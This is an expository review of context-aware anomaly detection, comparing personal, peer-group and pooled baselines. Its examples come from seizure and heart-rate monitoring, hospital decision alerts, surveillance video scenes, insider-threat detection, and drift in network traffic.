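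Seizure detectors can perform much worse on recordings from a different collection. In *PySeizure*, Chybowski, Abdullateef and colleagues (2025) tested on patients who were not in the training set and got an average AUC of 0.904 on CHB-MIT and 0.864 on a collection from Temple University Hospital. When they trained on CHB-MIT and tested on the Temple recordings, the AUC fell to 0.615. In the other direction it was 0.644 in their detailed results, though their abstract gives 0.762. The two collections differ in both patients and electrode arrangements, so the hospital is a context too. A baseline recorded from the patient on the hospital's own equipment would reflect both the patient and the electrode arrangement.

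There is less evidence on predicting seizures in new patients. Hariharan, Reghuvaran and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-FuseFormer*, trained patient-specific models that recognised an average of 98.9% of the windows from the hour before a seizure across 13 patients. A model trained on 12 patients did much worse on the thirteenth, chb23, until the researchers fine-tuned it on a little of that patient's data. They didn't repeat this test with any other patient.

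### Personal heart-rate alarms

Scalp electrodes are uncomfortable to wear for long, so researchers also look for seizures in heart rate, which a wearable device can record. *Personalizing Heart Rate-Based Seizure Detection Using Supervised SVM Transfer Learning* (De Cooman, Vandecasteele and colleagues, 2020) used 2,172 hours of heart recordings from 24 hospital patients with epilepsy. Its detector finds sharp rises in heart rate, then classifies each as a seizure or not from the heart rate at the start and at the peak.

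They compared a general model, trained on the other patients, with several ways of making it personal. A model trained only on the patient's own data raised fewer false alarms but missed many more seizures, because most patients had too few seizures to learn from. A compromise starts from the general model's weights w and looks for personal weights w̃ that minimise

½‖w̃ − w‖² + D · Σ cₖ ξₖ.

The first term penalises moving away from the general model. In the second, ξₖ is the error on the patient's k-th rise in heart rate, and cₖ gives more weight to seizures, which are rare. The larger D is, the further the patient's own data can move the result from the general model. De Cooman and colleagues started with D = 0.1 for patients with fewer than ten seizures and D = 100 for those with more.

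They also rebuilt three published detectors and tested a general and a personal version of each.

| Detector | General: seizures caught | General: false alarms per hour | Personal: seizures caught | Personal: false alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Cooman, patient's data only | 75% | 3.0 | 58% | 2.2 |
| De Cooman, adapted general model | 75% | 3.0 | 71% | 1.9 |
| Osorio | 71% | 2.8 | 75% | 2.3 |
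| Van Elmpt | 59% | 3.4 | 76% | 4.9 |
| Jeppesen | 51% | 2.8 | 46% | 2.0 |

The adapted model cut false alarms by 37%. It detected seizures at a rate four points lower than the general model, but the difference could be due to chance. The Jeppesen detector is the closest to a novelty detector, because its designers built it around the patient's own non-seizure data. Its personal version raised 29% fewer false alarms and caught slightly fewer seizures. But De Cooman and colleagues chose its threshold using recordings with marked seizures, so it doesn't test learning from normal data alone.

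Personalizing detectors didn't always help. Van Elmpt's detector caught many more seizures when personalized, but its false alarms also rose by almost half. Some patients' seizures barely changed their heart rate, which a personal threshold can't fix. Only 84.7% of all the seizures came with a heart rate rise sharp enough for De Cooman's detector to consider.

Adapting a detector to a patient could also make it too narrow. For some patients, the detector learned the large rises that came with most of their seizures and then missed an unusually mild one. A detector that learns only what is normal for the patient would not depend on the pattern of past seizures, but it would still miss a seizure if the rise was ordinary for that patient.

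At 1.9 false alarms an hour, the best detector would give about 46 a day. The patients were also confined to a hospital room. In daily life they would climb stairs and run for buses. A personal baseline alone doesn't account for such activity, so a heart-rate detector could mistake exercise for a seizure. De Cooman and colleagues propose combining heart rate with other signals.

### When the doctor's decision is the behaviour

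A personal baseline requires a history. Doctors may decide to admit a patient to hospital with pneumonia only once in that patient's life, so there would be no earlier decisions to compare it with. In the pneumonia study by Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, the context was the patient's condition, so the baseline came from similar patients.

In a follow-up on the same data, Valko and colleagues compared several distances for measuring how similar patients are. Plain distance weights every attribute equally, so a symptom that has no bearing on admission counts as much as one that decides it. A learned distance called neighbourhood component analysis gives more weight to attributes that help predict the admission decision.

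The researchers scored each method by the area under the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, since a hospital would not tolerate more. On this scale, chance is 2.5% and a perfect detector scores 100%. One model estimated the usual decision by giving closer patients more weight. With the learned distance, it scored 18.0% using all patients and 20.2% using the nearest 40. With plain distance, it scored 8.0% in both cases. A naive Bayes model scored 11.6% using all patients and between 16.4% and 17.6% using the nearest 40, depending on the distance.

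The comparison includes only 77 normal test decisions, so a false-alarm rate of 5% allows at most three false alarms. Ranking one or two normal patients differently could noticeably change the scores, so the largest differences, such as 8.0% against 20.2%, are more convincing than the small ones.

The later system that Hauskrecht and colleagues built for heart-surgery patients covers hundreds of kinds of decision, including 335 laboratory tests and 407 medications. A separate model for each decision y estimates its probability given the patient's state x. The novelty score is 1 − P(y|x). To avoid alarms about decisions that stop looking odd a day later, the system scores each decision against the patient's state both before and after it, and uses the lower score:

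alert score = min[1 − P(y|x before), 1 − P(y|x after)].

Three physicians reviewed each of the system's 222 alerts, and an alert counted as useful if at least two of them found it so. By that standard, 55% were useful. The share was 66% for alerts about missing laboratory tests but only 40% for those about missing medications, and it was 25% for the weakest alerts and 66% for the strongest. The researchers had picked the 222 from 4,870 candidates and favoured high scores, so the 55% is higher than a hospital would see if it showed doctors every candidate. Physicians reviewing the same alerts often disagreed, with pairs giving the same verdict on 59% to 80% of them.

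The system learns common practice, which is not always good practice. If most doctors make the same mistake, it will treat the mistake as normal and may flag the doctor who avoids it. It can also compare a patient with the wrong group. In one case it recommended continuing the blood thinner heparin, which is routine after heart surgery. But this patient had gone back into surgery because of persistent bleeding, and this appeared only in the written notes, which the system did not read. In another case it recommended stopping warfarin because a blood-clotting measure was high, though not too high for someone with a mechanical heart valve.

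## Can one notion of normal serve many camera scenes?

A surveillance camera usually watches one place, so the scene is an obvious context for detecting unusual events. Many recent video detectors nevertheless apply one model to every camera, so the operator doesn't have to collect data and retrain at each new site.

### Scenes, locations and times

*A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (Ramachandra, Jones and Vatsavai, 2020) describes video anomalies as scene-dependent. Cycling on a bike path in one scene is normal, but cycling on a similar-looking pavement in another is an anomaly. The survey also describes location-dependent anomalies, which are activities that are normal in one part of a scene but not in another. For example, people may normally walk on one patch of grass but not on another that looks the same.

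At a boxing match, a fight is normal in the ring but not in the audience. *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that correctly labelling the action and the scene may not be enough. The context c must then include the position in the picture. It may also have to include the time, since people entering a cinema at dawn are unusual even if they use the right door. For such cases, Ramachandra and colleagues suggest a separate model for each time of day.

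Such anomalies are rare in most test collections, so a detector that ignores location still does nearly as well on those collections. Ramachandra and Jones (2019) created a harder test, *Street Scene*, by filming a two-lane street with bike lanes and pavements from a fixed camera. The normal training video has 56,847 frames, and the test video contains 205 anomalous events of 17 types. Of these events, 125 are anomalous only because ordinary road users are in the wrong place: 61 involve jaywalking, 42 cyclists outside their lane, 10 cars outside theirs, 7 cyclists on the pavement and 5 illegally parked cars.

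### When can scenes share a model?

According to Ramachandra and colleagues, the scenes used to train a single model must be "consistent", meaning that the same things are normal in all of them. A truck backing up to a building is normal at a loading dock but may be an anomaly at another building. If one model is trained on both scenes, the dock's normal video masks the anomaly at the other building.

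Ramachandra and Jones add that a detector can learn that a scene has a restricted area only from normal video of that scene in which nobody enters the area. They conclude that a single model cannot represent such rules unless it amounts to a separate model for each scene.

That conclusion holds for a detector that receives only a moving object as input. A detector that also receives the background and the object's position could tell the scenes apart, so the contexts would no longer overlap. But it would still have no information about a camera's restricted areas if its training data included no normal video from that camera.

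Test collections don't share one set of norms either. *Cross-Domain Learning for Video Anomaly Detection with Limited Supervision* (Jain, Dabouei and Xu, 2024) limits its cross-collection tests to UCF-Crime and XD-Violence because the two define anomalies similarly. Smaller collections such as ShanghaiTech count subtler events as anomalies.

### From crime videos to a single street

Mumcu and colleagues argue that research on video anomaly detection has moved away from how people use surveillance cameras. They examined 46 papers from five major conferences in 2024 and 2025. All 46 described methods intended mainly for many scenes, and none built a location-dependent model. Twenty trained on videos labelled only as containing an anomaly or not, 16 relied on what a language model had already learned about what is normal, and only five measured whether the detector located the anomaly correctly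 in the picture.

The count of zero refers to location. One of the 46 papers presents an earlier version of a detector, described below, that takes the camera scene as an input.

Mumcu and colleagues also compared detectors on two collections, UCF-Crime and Street Scene. UCF-Crime contains internet videos from hundreds of cameras, with anomalies such as burglary and arson. The researchers took the UCF-Crime scores from each detector's own publication. For Street Scene, they ran the first four detectors in the table themselves and copied the last two results from earlier papers.

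| Detector | Training | AUC on UCF-Crime | AUC on Street Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADTree | None | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| EventVAD | None | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| LAVAD | None | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| VERA | Videos labelled as anomalous or normal | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Contextual GMM | Normal video of the scene | Not tested | 0.67 |
| MLLM-EVAD | Normal video of the scene | Not tested | 0.67 |

The three detectors without training use large pretrained models, which encode a general notion of what looks alarming. *Detecting Contextual Anomalies by Discovering Consistent Spatial Regions* (Yang and Radke, 2025) introduces Contextual GMM, which divides one scene into regions where objects behave alike and fits a mixture of bell curves to the normal behaviour in each region. A pedestrian in the roadway then gets a low probability, although the same person on the pavement would not.

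VERA's score of 0.00 on Street Scene should be an AUC of 0.5. VERA labels each frame normal or anomalous, and it labeled every Street Scene frame normal, so all the scores tie. It therefore does no better than chance on this street, and its drop is 0.36, the same as VADTree's. The failure is striking because VERA's training included all the anomalous videos in the Street Scene test set.

The other scores may have fallen for several reasons. Street Scene may be harder, but we can't tell how much harder from this table because neither scene-trained detector has a score on UCF-Crime. Under this measure, a detector can also score higher on UCF-Crime by recognising which videos contain a crime. Street Scene has a single camera, so differences between cameras can't help.

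Comparing detectors on Street Scene alone avoids both problems. The two scene-trained detectors lead the three untrained ones by 0.11 to 0.18. However, the detectors differ in much more than access to normal video of the street. The study doesn't compare pooled and per-scene versions of one architecture, the comparison that made the factory machine experiments informative. Nor did any of the first four detectors learn from the pooled normal video of many cameras. The result suggests that general ideas about crime and accidents are a poor guide to jaywalking and illegal parking, but it doesn't measure how much pooling worsens detection.

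Michael Jones, who co-wrote the study, helped create Street Scene, and he and his three co-authors developed MLLM-EVAD. Their preferred kind of detector also scored only 0.67, which is closer to chance than to perfect. Mumcu and colleagues say the figures are meant to illustrate structural limitations, not to serve as a ranking. They accept that a general model is useful when an operator only wants to find common anomalies such as fighting or falling.

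### Detectors that ignore the background

A single model can transfer well between scenes with the same rules. *A Background-Agnostic Framework with Adversarial Training for Abnormal Event Detection in Video* (Georgescu, Ionescu and colleagues, 2020) uses a pretrained object detector to cut each object out of the picture, deliberately discarding the background. Autoencoders then reconstruct the object's appearance and movement, and classifiers evaluate the result. Georgescu and colleagues say the method works across scenes only if normal events are "defined identically" in them.

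They trained the same detector on the collection used for the test and on other collections. The table gives the AUC over all test frames combined.

| Test collection | Trained on the same collection | Trained on another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Avenue | 0.923 | 0.836 (ShanghaiTech) |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.827 | 0.763 (Avenue) |
| UCSD Ped2 | 0.987 | 0.906 (ShanghaiTech) |
| UCSD Ped2 | 0.987 | 0.870 (Avenue) |
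| Subway Exit | 0.937 | 0.924 (Avenue) |
| Subway Exit | 0.937 | 0.928 (UCSD Ped2) |

The losses range from 0.009 to 0.117. Georgescu and colleagues attribute them partly to differences in camera angle, frame rate and resolution, which would matter even if every scene had the same rules. Training on Avenue and UCSD Ped2 together gave 0.923 on Subway Exit, no better than training on either alone. The first three collections mostly show pedestrian areas where a cyclist counts as an anomaly, so this is a favourable test for a shared notion of normal.

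*VQ-VAD* (2026) repeats the comparison with a detector based on people's poses. The detector had an AUC of 0.751 on ShanghaiTech when trained on ordinary movements from a separate collection, and 0.806 when trained on ShanghaiTech itself. On NWPU Campus, a collection with 43 scenes and some scene-dependent anomalies, the AUCs were 0.615 and 0.617. Training on NWPU Campus itself barely helped, perhaps because poses contain little information about where people are.

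### Telling the detector which scene it is

Sun and Gong (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Contrast for Scene-aware Video Anomaly Detection*, let the background supply the context. Their system works as follows:

1. A pretrained network masks out the people and vehicles and turns the remaining background into a list of numbers that describes the scene.
2. An encoder combines this list with a description of one object's appearance or movement and produces a code.
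3. A decoder reconstructs only the object's description, so errors in redrawing the background don't affect the novelty score.
4. During training, extra penalties pull together the codes of objects from the same scene and, within a scene, those of the same kind of object or action. They push other codes apart.
5. In use, the system replaces a new object's code with a weighted average of stored normal codes, giving more weight to similar ones, and measures how badly the decoder then reconstructs the object.

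A cyclist in a scene without cyclists should therefore match the stored codes poorly, even if another scene has plenty of them.

No public collection directly tested scene-dependent anomalies, so Sun and Gong built their own from ShanghaiTech. They paired scenes 01 and 02 and moved some test videos of cyclists in scene 01 into the training data, so that cycling became normal there but remained an anomaly in scene 02. They made two more pairs in the same way. On scenes 10 and 12, four older detectors had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.67, while the new detector reached 0.873.

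That gap overstates what the scene contributes, because the detectors differ in many other ways. Sun and Gong also ran a fairer test by removing the scene from their own network, and they report the results for two of the three pairs.

| Version of the network | All of ShanghaiTech | Scenes 01 and 02 | Scenes 04 and 08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the scene | 0.808 | 0.786 | 0.764 |
| With the scene | 0.807 | 0.810 | 0.782 |
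| With the scene and the extra penalties | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.800 |

Adding the scene raised the AUC by about 0.02 where the rules conflict and made no difference on the full collection, where the rules rarely conflict. The version without the scene already matched or beat the best older detector on both pairs (0.784 and 0.752). Only some of the anomalies in each pair depend on the scene, so the gain on those events may be larger than the average.

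A newer detector receives the scene's identity as an embedding. *A Unified Score Matching Paradigm for Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to remove noise from normal video, and a frame gets a high anomaly score if the network's correction is large. On ShanghaiTech, adding the scene to a basic version raised the AUC over all frames from 0.764 to 0.769 and the average AUC within each video from 0.841 to 0.863. On NWPU Campus, the complete detector reached 0.769 and 0.781 on the same two measures, ahead of every earlier method in the comparison.

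Cao and colleagues didn't measure detection on NWPU Campus with and without scene information, which would be the most informative test of scene-dependent rules. On that dataset, they made the comparison only for predicting anomalies in advance, where adding scene information raised the AUC from 0.681 to 0.686.

A scene label also does not solve the boxing example, because the ring and the audience belong to the same scene. Sun and Gong's network describes the background of the whole picture but not the object's position. Cao and colleagues' network uses a small area around each object, which may include the ropes of the ring, but it would not distinguish two identical patches of grass.

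### Letting the user say what is abnormal

Some systems take a scene's rules from the user instead of learning them from video. With *AnyAnomaly* (Ahn, Jo and colleagues, 2025), an operator can type "car" for a campus camera and "person" for a road camera, without retraining. The system picks four frames from each short segment of video, and a pretrained vision-language model rates how clearly the typed event appears. The model rates the best-matching frame, a copy that highlights the relevant area, and a grid that shows movement over time, and the system combines the ratings.

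Ahn and colleagues sorted the anomalies in ShanghaiTech into 11 types and tested each separately. The average AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.780 for simply asking the model about every frame. The AUC for individual types ranged from 0.601 for running to 0.992 for hand trucks. But the operator has to think of the event in advance and type it in, which makes this a search rather than novelty detection.

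Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection under Weak Supervision*, treat the user's definition of an anomaly as a variable z alongside the video v. For example, a hospital may want an alarm for people without masks during a flu outbreak but not afterwards. The correct label for the same video then changes with the policy, but it is fixed once z is also given. Their detector, LaGoVAD, was trained on 35,279 videos. They tested it under five definitions, each counting only some of a dataset's anomaly types as abnormal, and its average AUC on XD-Violence was 0.857.

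Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, found that this test barely measures whether the detector follows the definition. The AUC compares frames showing the requested anomaly with normal frames and with frames showing other anomalies, and it weights the two comparisons by their share of the pairs, as it does with pooled videos. On XD-Violence, normal frames make up 87.9% of the comparison frames. LaGoVAD scored 0.903 against normal frames and 0.554 against other anomalies, for a weighted average of about 0.86. A part of LaGoVAD that never receives the definition scored 0.847 in the same test, compared with 0.859 for the whole detector.

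Song and Lee then left out the normal frames and asked for one type of anomaly at a time. LaGoVAD's AUC was between 0.41 and 0.49 on three collections, no better than chance. InternVL3, a general vision-language model, scored between 0.65 and 0.71, and their own method, DeCoS, between 0.76 and 0.87. DeCoS compares how well a frame fits the requested definition with how well it fits the alternatives, then multiplies the result by a general anomaly score from a separate, frozen detector.

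This multiplication limits what a user can ask for. If the frozen detector gives walking on grass a score near zero, the product stays near zero whatever definition the user supplies. Song and Lee's tests use events such as shootings and explosions, which are alarming almost anywhere, and they say their results don't extend to arbitrary definitions.

Users can also add rules to what a detector learns from a scene. *Cerberus* (2025) describes a system that derives a scene's rules from its normal video and lets supervisors add others in plain language, for example that cycling is allowed only by day. Such a rule is easy to add if somebody knows it. But Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *ComplexVAD* that a detector needs normal video of the scene to learn habits nobody has written down, such as which patch of grass people avoid.

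## What happens when normal differs between users and changes over time?

Companies that monitor their networks for intruders face both problems. Suppose a company's backup operator copies 500 GB to an outside data centre every night, while an accountant there sends out about 2 GB a day. A 500 GB transfer is routine for the operator but could be theft if it came from the accountant. Over the years the company also hires people and replaces software, so old records become a worse guide to what is normal.

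### Baselines for users, peer groups and the whole company

A company-wide baseline is a pooled detector. If its training data include the nightly backup, it will miss an accountant stealing the same amount of data. Removing the backups from the training data causes a false alarm every night.

A separate baseline for each user avoids both errors, since 500 GB is 250 times the accountant's usual volume. But new employees have no history to build a baseline from. A user's baseline also doesn't show whether that user's normal behavior is unusual compared with other people's, as *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) points out. An employee who was already stealing files when monitoring began matches their own baseline, as does a patient with long-standing diabetes.

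The paper therefore also compares each user with a peer group, such as people in the same role. For a measurement m, such as the number of applications a user opens, it suggests the score

z(u) = (m(u) − median) / (1.4826 · MAD + ε).

The median is taken over the peer group, and MAD is the median distance of the group's members from it. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

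Suppose seven accountants send out 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 200 GB in one day. The median is 3 and the MAD is 1, so the last accountant scores about 133. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same person would score only 2.3, because the 200 GB inflates both. Nobody in a group of n people can score above (n − 1)/√n with the mean and standard deviation, so in a group of ten or fewer, a threshold of 3 would never raise an alarm, however much data one of them stole.

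Some systems combine several baselines. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) keeps a running average of each user's activity and trains an isolation forest for each role. For data exports, it scores only users who stand out clearly from their peers. This prevents false alarms when a whole department exports its files at the end of the year, but it misses thefts that stay within the group's usual range.

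Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling*, measured how much peer groups and time of day reduce alerts at a large company. They counted how many different machines each of 7,504 employees logged in to in each hour. After 20 days of training, their models raised an alert in the following week whenever a count exceeded the range expected to hold 99% of counts. In the version with time and peer groups, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with its own average rate λ for each hour h, weekday d and group g:

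y ~ Poisson(λ(h, d, g)).

The table shows the share of counts that triggered an alert. The groups were either the 12 divisions in the personnel records or eight clusters of people who logged in to similar machines.

| What the model takes into account | Divisions | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pooled) | 1.10% | 1.10% |
| Hour and weekday | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| Peer group | 0.70% | 0.69% |
| Hour, weekday and peer group | 0.63% | 0.63% |
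| Hour, weekday, peer group and login protocol | 0.60% | 0.57% |

Over the 439,689 counts in the test week, the reduction from 1.10% to 0.57% cut the number of alerts from about 4,800 to 2,500. However, the researchers had no record of real attacks, and a detector that never raises an alert would score best on this measure. Securonix, a security software company, funded the study.

A second measure, which estimates how well each model predicts new data, gives better evidence that the context matters. Adding the hour and weekday to the pooled model improved this measure by about 11,300 points. Adding the divisions improved it by a further 2,300, and adding the clusters instead of the divisions improved it by 7,400. Hawryluk and colleagues explain that people in one division may do different work, and employees who move between divisions often keep their old tasks or take on entirely different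 ones.

Peer groups also make the hourly baselines feasible. A 20-day training period contains each hour of the week at most three times, which is too few to learn one person's habits for, say, Tuesdays at 3 p.m. A group of several hundred people provides far more data for the same hour.

### Recurring contexts and one-way drift

If the pooled distribution of activity changes between two periods, there are two possible reasons. At time t it is

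pₜ(x) = Σ pₜ(c) pₜ(x|c).

The mix of contexts, pₜ(c), may have changed, as it does every night and every weekend. Or the distribution of data within a context, pₜ(x|c), may have changed, which is concept drift.

Conditioning on the context handles patterns that recur with the hour, weekday or season, because data from previous Sundays remain a good guide to the next one. Updating the detector to follow these patterns would be a mistake. A detector retrained each week on the previous week's data would learn from a Christmas shutdown that an empty network is normal, then raise alarms when everyone returned to work. By the following Christmas, it would no longer treat an empty network as normal.

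When normal behaviour drifts, a detector has to be updated, because conditioning on the date doesn't help if the date never returns. A detector running in 2015, for example, has no data from an earlier 2015, so it has to learn from new data and discard what no longer holds. People's habits drift as they take on different tasks, develop new interests or gain experience, according to *Detecting Data Leakage from Databases on Android Apps with Concept Drift* (2018). Its method fits a straight line to how much a user's behaviour has changed over time, and raises an alarm only if the latest change exceeds the line by more than a standard deviation. It therefore tolerates larger changes from people whose behaviour has been changing at an increasing rate.

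Some changes are temporary but don't recur on a schedule. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who had permission to log in to 45 destinations in the first week of a dataset, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. A baseline updated in the third week would accept hundreds of destinations that were no longer normal in the fifth. Temporary changes like this also cause false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) notes that false alarms often come from legitimate work that looks like an attack.

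### Ten years of network traffic

*AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) measures how detectors' performance changes as time passes after training. It uses Kyoto-2006+, a dataset of network traffic recorded at Kyoto University from November 2006 to December 2015. The traffic comes from 348 honeypots, which are decoy computers meant to attract attackers. Each connection has 14 features, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent.

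Dragoi and colleagues trained 11 detectors on data from 2006–2010 and tested them on other connections from the same years, on data from 2011–2013 and on data from 2014–2015. They calculated the AUC for each year and averaged it over each period, which avoids the distortions of a pooled AUC.

| Detector | Novelty score | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | Distance from a centre in a learned representation | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
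| Local outlier factor | Density compared with that around neighbouring points | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.350 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random cuts isolate the point | 0.861 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| COPOD | How extreme the values are | 0.856 | 0.542 | 0.504 |
| BERT (language model) | How badly it predicts hidden features | 0.845 | 0.861 | 0.282 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.810 | 0.441 | 0.200 |
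| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the training data | 0.769 | 0.714 | 0.496 |
| Mean of all 11 | | 0.822 | 0.635 | 0.358 |

Testing on data from the training years does not reveal this decline. It is also a poor way to predict which detector will do best later, since Deep SVDD was the best in the first two periods but COPOD was the best in the last, when it performed only at chance level.

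In 2014–2015, ten of the 11 detectors had an AUC below 0.5, so they tended to rank attacks as more normal than ordinary traffic. Reversing the autoencoder's scores would give an AUC of 0.80, but nobody would know to reverse them without labelled attacks. Dragoi and colleagues compared the distributions and found that attacks from 2014–2015 resembled normal traffic from the training years, while normal traffic from 2014–2015 differed greatly from it. The old normal data therefore made the new attacks look normal, much as normal video from one scene can make anomalies in another look normal.

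The decline was uneven. The share of DNS traffic, the lookups that translate website names into addresses, rose from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. In the same collection, Han and colleagues found sharp changes in normal traffic in 2011 and 2014 but slow change in other years. A company therefore can't use these results to predict how many months a detector will last. Honeypots are also an unusual source, because legitimate users have little reason to contact them, and 89.5% of the connections in the collection are attacks.

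Dragoi and colleagues also trained the language model year by year, using data only up to 2010. Distillation, which trains a new copy on each year's data while teaching it to imitate the previous copy, worked best. It raised the AUC on later years by just over 3% on average, compared with ordinary training on all the data together. This gain is small next to the drop in the table, which suggests that a detector needs data from the new period.

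### Learning the new normal

Han and colleagues developed a method for updating a detector without labeling all the new data. The method first adjusts the detector's scores to behave like probabilities, then tests whether the scores of old and new data follow the same distribution. If they don't, it picks a small set of new samples that best accounts for the difference. An analyst checks these samples and removes any anomalies. The detector then learns from the rest, with a penalty for changing the weights that matter most for the old data that is still valid.

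They tried it for 18 weeks on the security logs of a Chinese electricity company, with a separate model for each device. The table gives the number of false alarms for three of the devices.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, not updated | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | Not updated |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

Han and colleagues traced the shift on device B to a large change in the number of users and to the use of a file-transfer service. Device C had restarted after a system update, which changed the order in which its programs ran. Updating the model in week 9 reduced false alarms in week 18 by 91% on B and 97% on C. The test found no shift on device A, although false alarms there rose more than fivefold. The company had no record of real attacks, so the trial measured only false alarms, and a model that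 had learned to accept everything would have produced none.

Han and colleagues tested the method on supercomputer logs with known anomalies. One update reduced false alarms from 2,404 to 1,491 and missed anomalies from 135 to 120. Retraining on old and new data with the same number of labels left 2,238 false alarms and 233 missed anomalies.

Newer methods try to do without the analyst. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) describes a detector that labels new traffic itself and learns from its own labels. On three collections, including the Kyoto traffic, it outperformed the method of Han and colleagues by up to 11.72% in F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Unlike a novelty detector, it also trains on known attacks. If it labels a new attack as normal, the next update reinforces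 the mistake.

Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, reduce this risk by updating the detector only on samples it classifies with high confidence. They tested this on 15 tabular datasets with artificial shifts. However, the normal inputs that have changed most also look most like anomalies, so they are the least likely to be used for updates.

Frequent updates can work well when the data are clean. *IDSForge* (2026) learns the normal traffic to each server separately and was updated daily in a five-day test. Its F1 was 97.55% after one day of attack-free traffic and 99.65% by the end of the week. Two detectors that learn from labelled attacks reached 78.57% and 63.29% after two days. But the updates used only traffic known to be harmless, and five days are too short to show how such a detector would perform under changes like those at Kyoto.

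Updating a detector doesn't prevent every false alarm. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tested detectors that track which programs start other programs and open files, on a computer whose activity kept changing. One cautious detector flagged less than 1% of normal activity, but the others flagged more than 23%. For two of these detectors, about half of the false alarms came from activities that were in the training data but were rare. For example, one system process ran more than 2,000 different scripts to collect hardware information. More recent data would help little if each script remained rare, but treating the process as its own context might help.

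### Testing for drift within each context

A test that compares all old scores with all new ones can mistake a change of context for drift. Data from Christmas week would probably fail such a test, even if what is normal at Christmas had not changed. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, test whether the data have changed for a given context. In their example, a camera photographs animals day and night. The test should raise no alarm if a night-time batch contains only wolves and owls, even though the reference data also contain daytime animals. It should treat an owl in a daytime batch as a change.

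To compare two sets of images, they use a similarity function k that is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones. The standard measure of the difference between a reference set and a new set is

mean k(ref, ref) + mean k(new, new) − 2 · mean k(ref, new),

which is close to 0 if both sets come from the same distribution. The test adds the context as follows:

1. Collect reference images and a recent batch, and record the context of every image, such as the time of day.
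2. Set aside some of the recent contexts, for example a quarter of them.
3. For each context set aside, calculate the difference between reference and recent images, giving most of the weight to images from similar contexts.
4. Average the results to get a single number, t.
5. Train a classifier to estimate e(c), the probability that an image with context c comes from the recent batch.
6. Relabel all the images at random, as recent with probability e(c) and as reference otherwise, and calculate t again. Repeat this many times.
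7. Raise an alarm if only a small share of the random relabellings, such as 5%, gives a larger t than the real labels.

Suppose the reference set has 500 day and 500 night images, and the recent batch has 200 day and 800 night images. Then e(c) is 800/1,300, or about 0.62, for night images and 200/700, or about 0.29, for day images. Relabelling images at random with these probabilities gives a "recent" set with 800 night images on average, so the extra night images don't make the real batch look unusual. An ordinary test would label every image "recent" with probability 0.5, giving only 650 night images on average, and would probably raise an alarm.

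In simulations where only the mix of contexts changed, the method kept false alarms at the intended rate, while ordinary tests raised far too many. A simpler method compares the recent batch with a subset of the reference data that has the same mix of contexts. This also controlled false alarms well in the simplest simulations, but it detected real changes less often because it still compares images from different contexts. The simpler method no longer controlled false alarms when the context was a classifier's probabilities for six groups of objects in photographs.

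Ignoring the context can also hide real drift. When the photographs changed in only one or two of the six groups, the context-aware test detected the change more reliably than an ordinary test. When three or more groups changed, the two tests did equally well.

The test requires that every context in the recent batch also occur in the reference data, so it can't be used on images of the first snowfall if the reference images are all from summer. It also evaluates whole batches, so it can show an operator that the baseline needs attention, but not which input is novel or whether an attacker caused the change.

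### Attackers who exploit the baseline

Unlike a worn-out pump, an intruder can adapt to the detector. Intruders often use a company's own administration tools, which is called living off the land. *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in other countries, warns that weak defences make such activity hard to distinguish from legitimate work, even at organisations with mature security.

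Per-user baselines make it harder for an intruder to blend in, because they have to behave like the owner of the stolen account rather than like anyone at the company. *METANOIA* (2025) notes that imitating normal behaviour takes careful planning, because the attack still has to achieve its aim. But per-user baselines help an intruder who has stolen a backup operator's account. The detector treats a 500 GB transfer from that account as routine, because the account name doesn't show who is using it.

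An intruder can also change the baseline. Suppose the detector sets the accountant's baseline each day to 90% of the old baseline plus 10% of that day's volume, and raises an alarm when the day's volume exceeds 1.5 times the old baseline. An intruder who sends exactly 1.5 times the baseline every day raises it by 5% a day. Starting from a baseline of 2 GB, the daily transfer reaches 500 GB after about 15 weeks without an alarm.

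If each day's volume counts for only 1% of the baseline, the same increase takes almost three years. But the detector also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes. If the accountant's work doubles to 4 GB a day, the detector raises false alarms for 41 days instead of four. Comparing the current baseline with an old copy would expose the intruder even with fast updates, because the rise from 2 GB to more than 300 GB would be obvious.

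Peer-group baselines are harder to manipulate. If the baseline is the average of 100 accountants and the other 99 keep sending 2 GB a day, the intruder can never send more than about 3 GB without an alarm. A median would move even less than the average.

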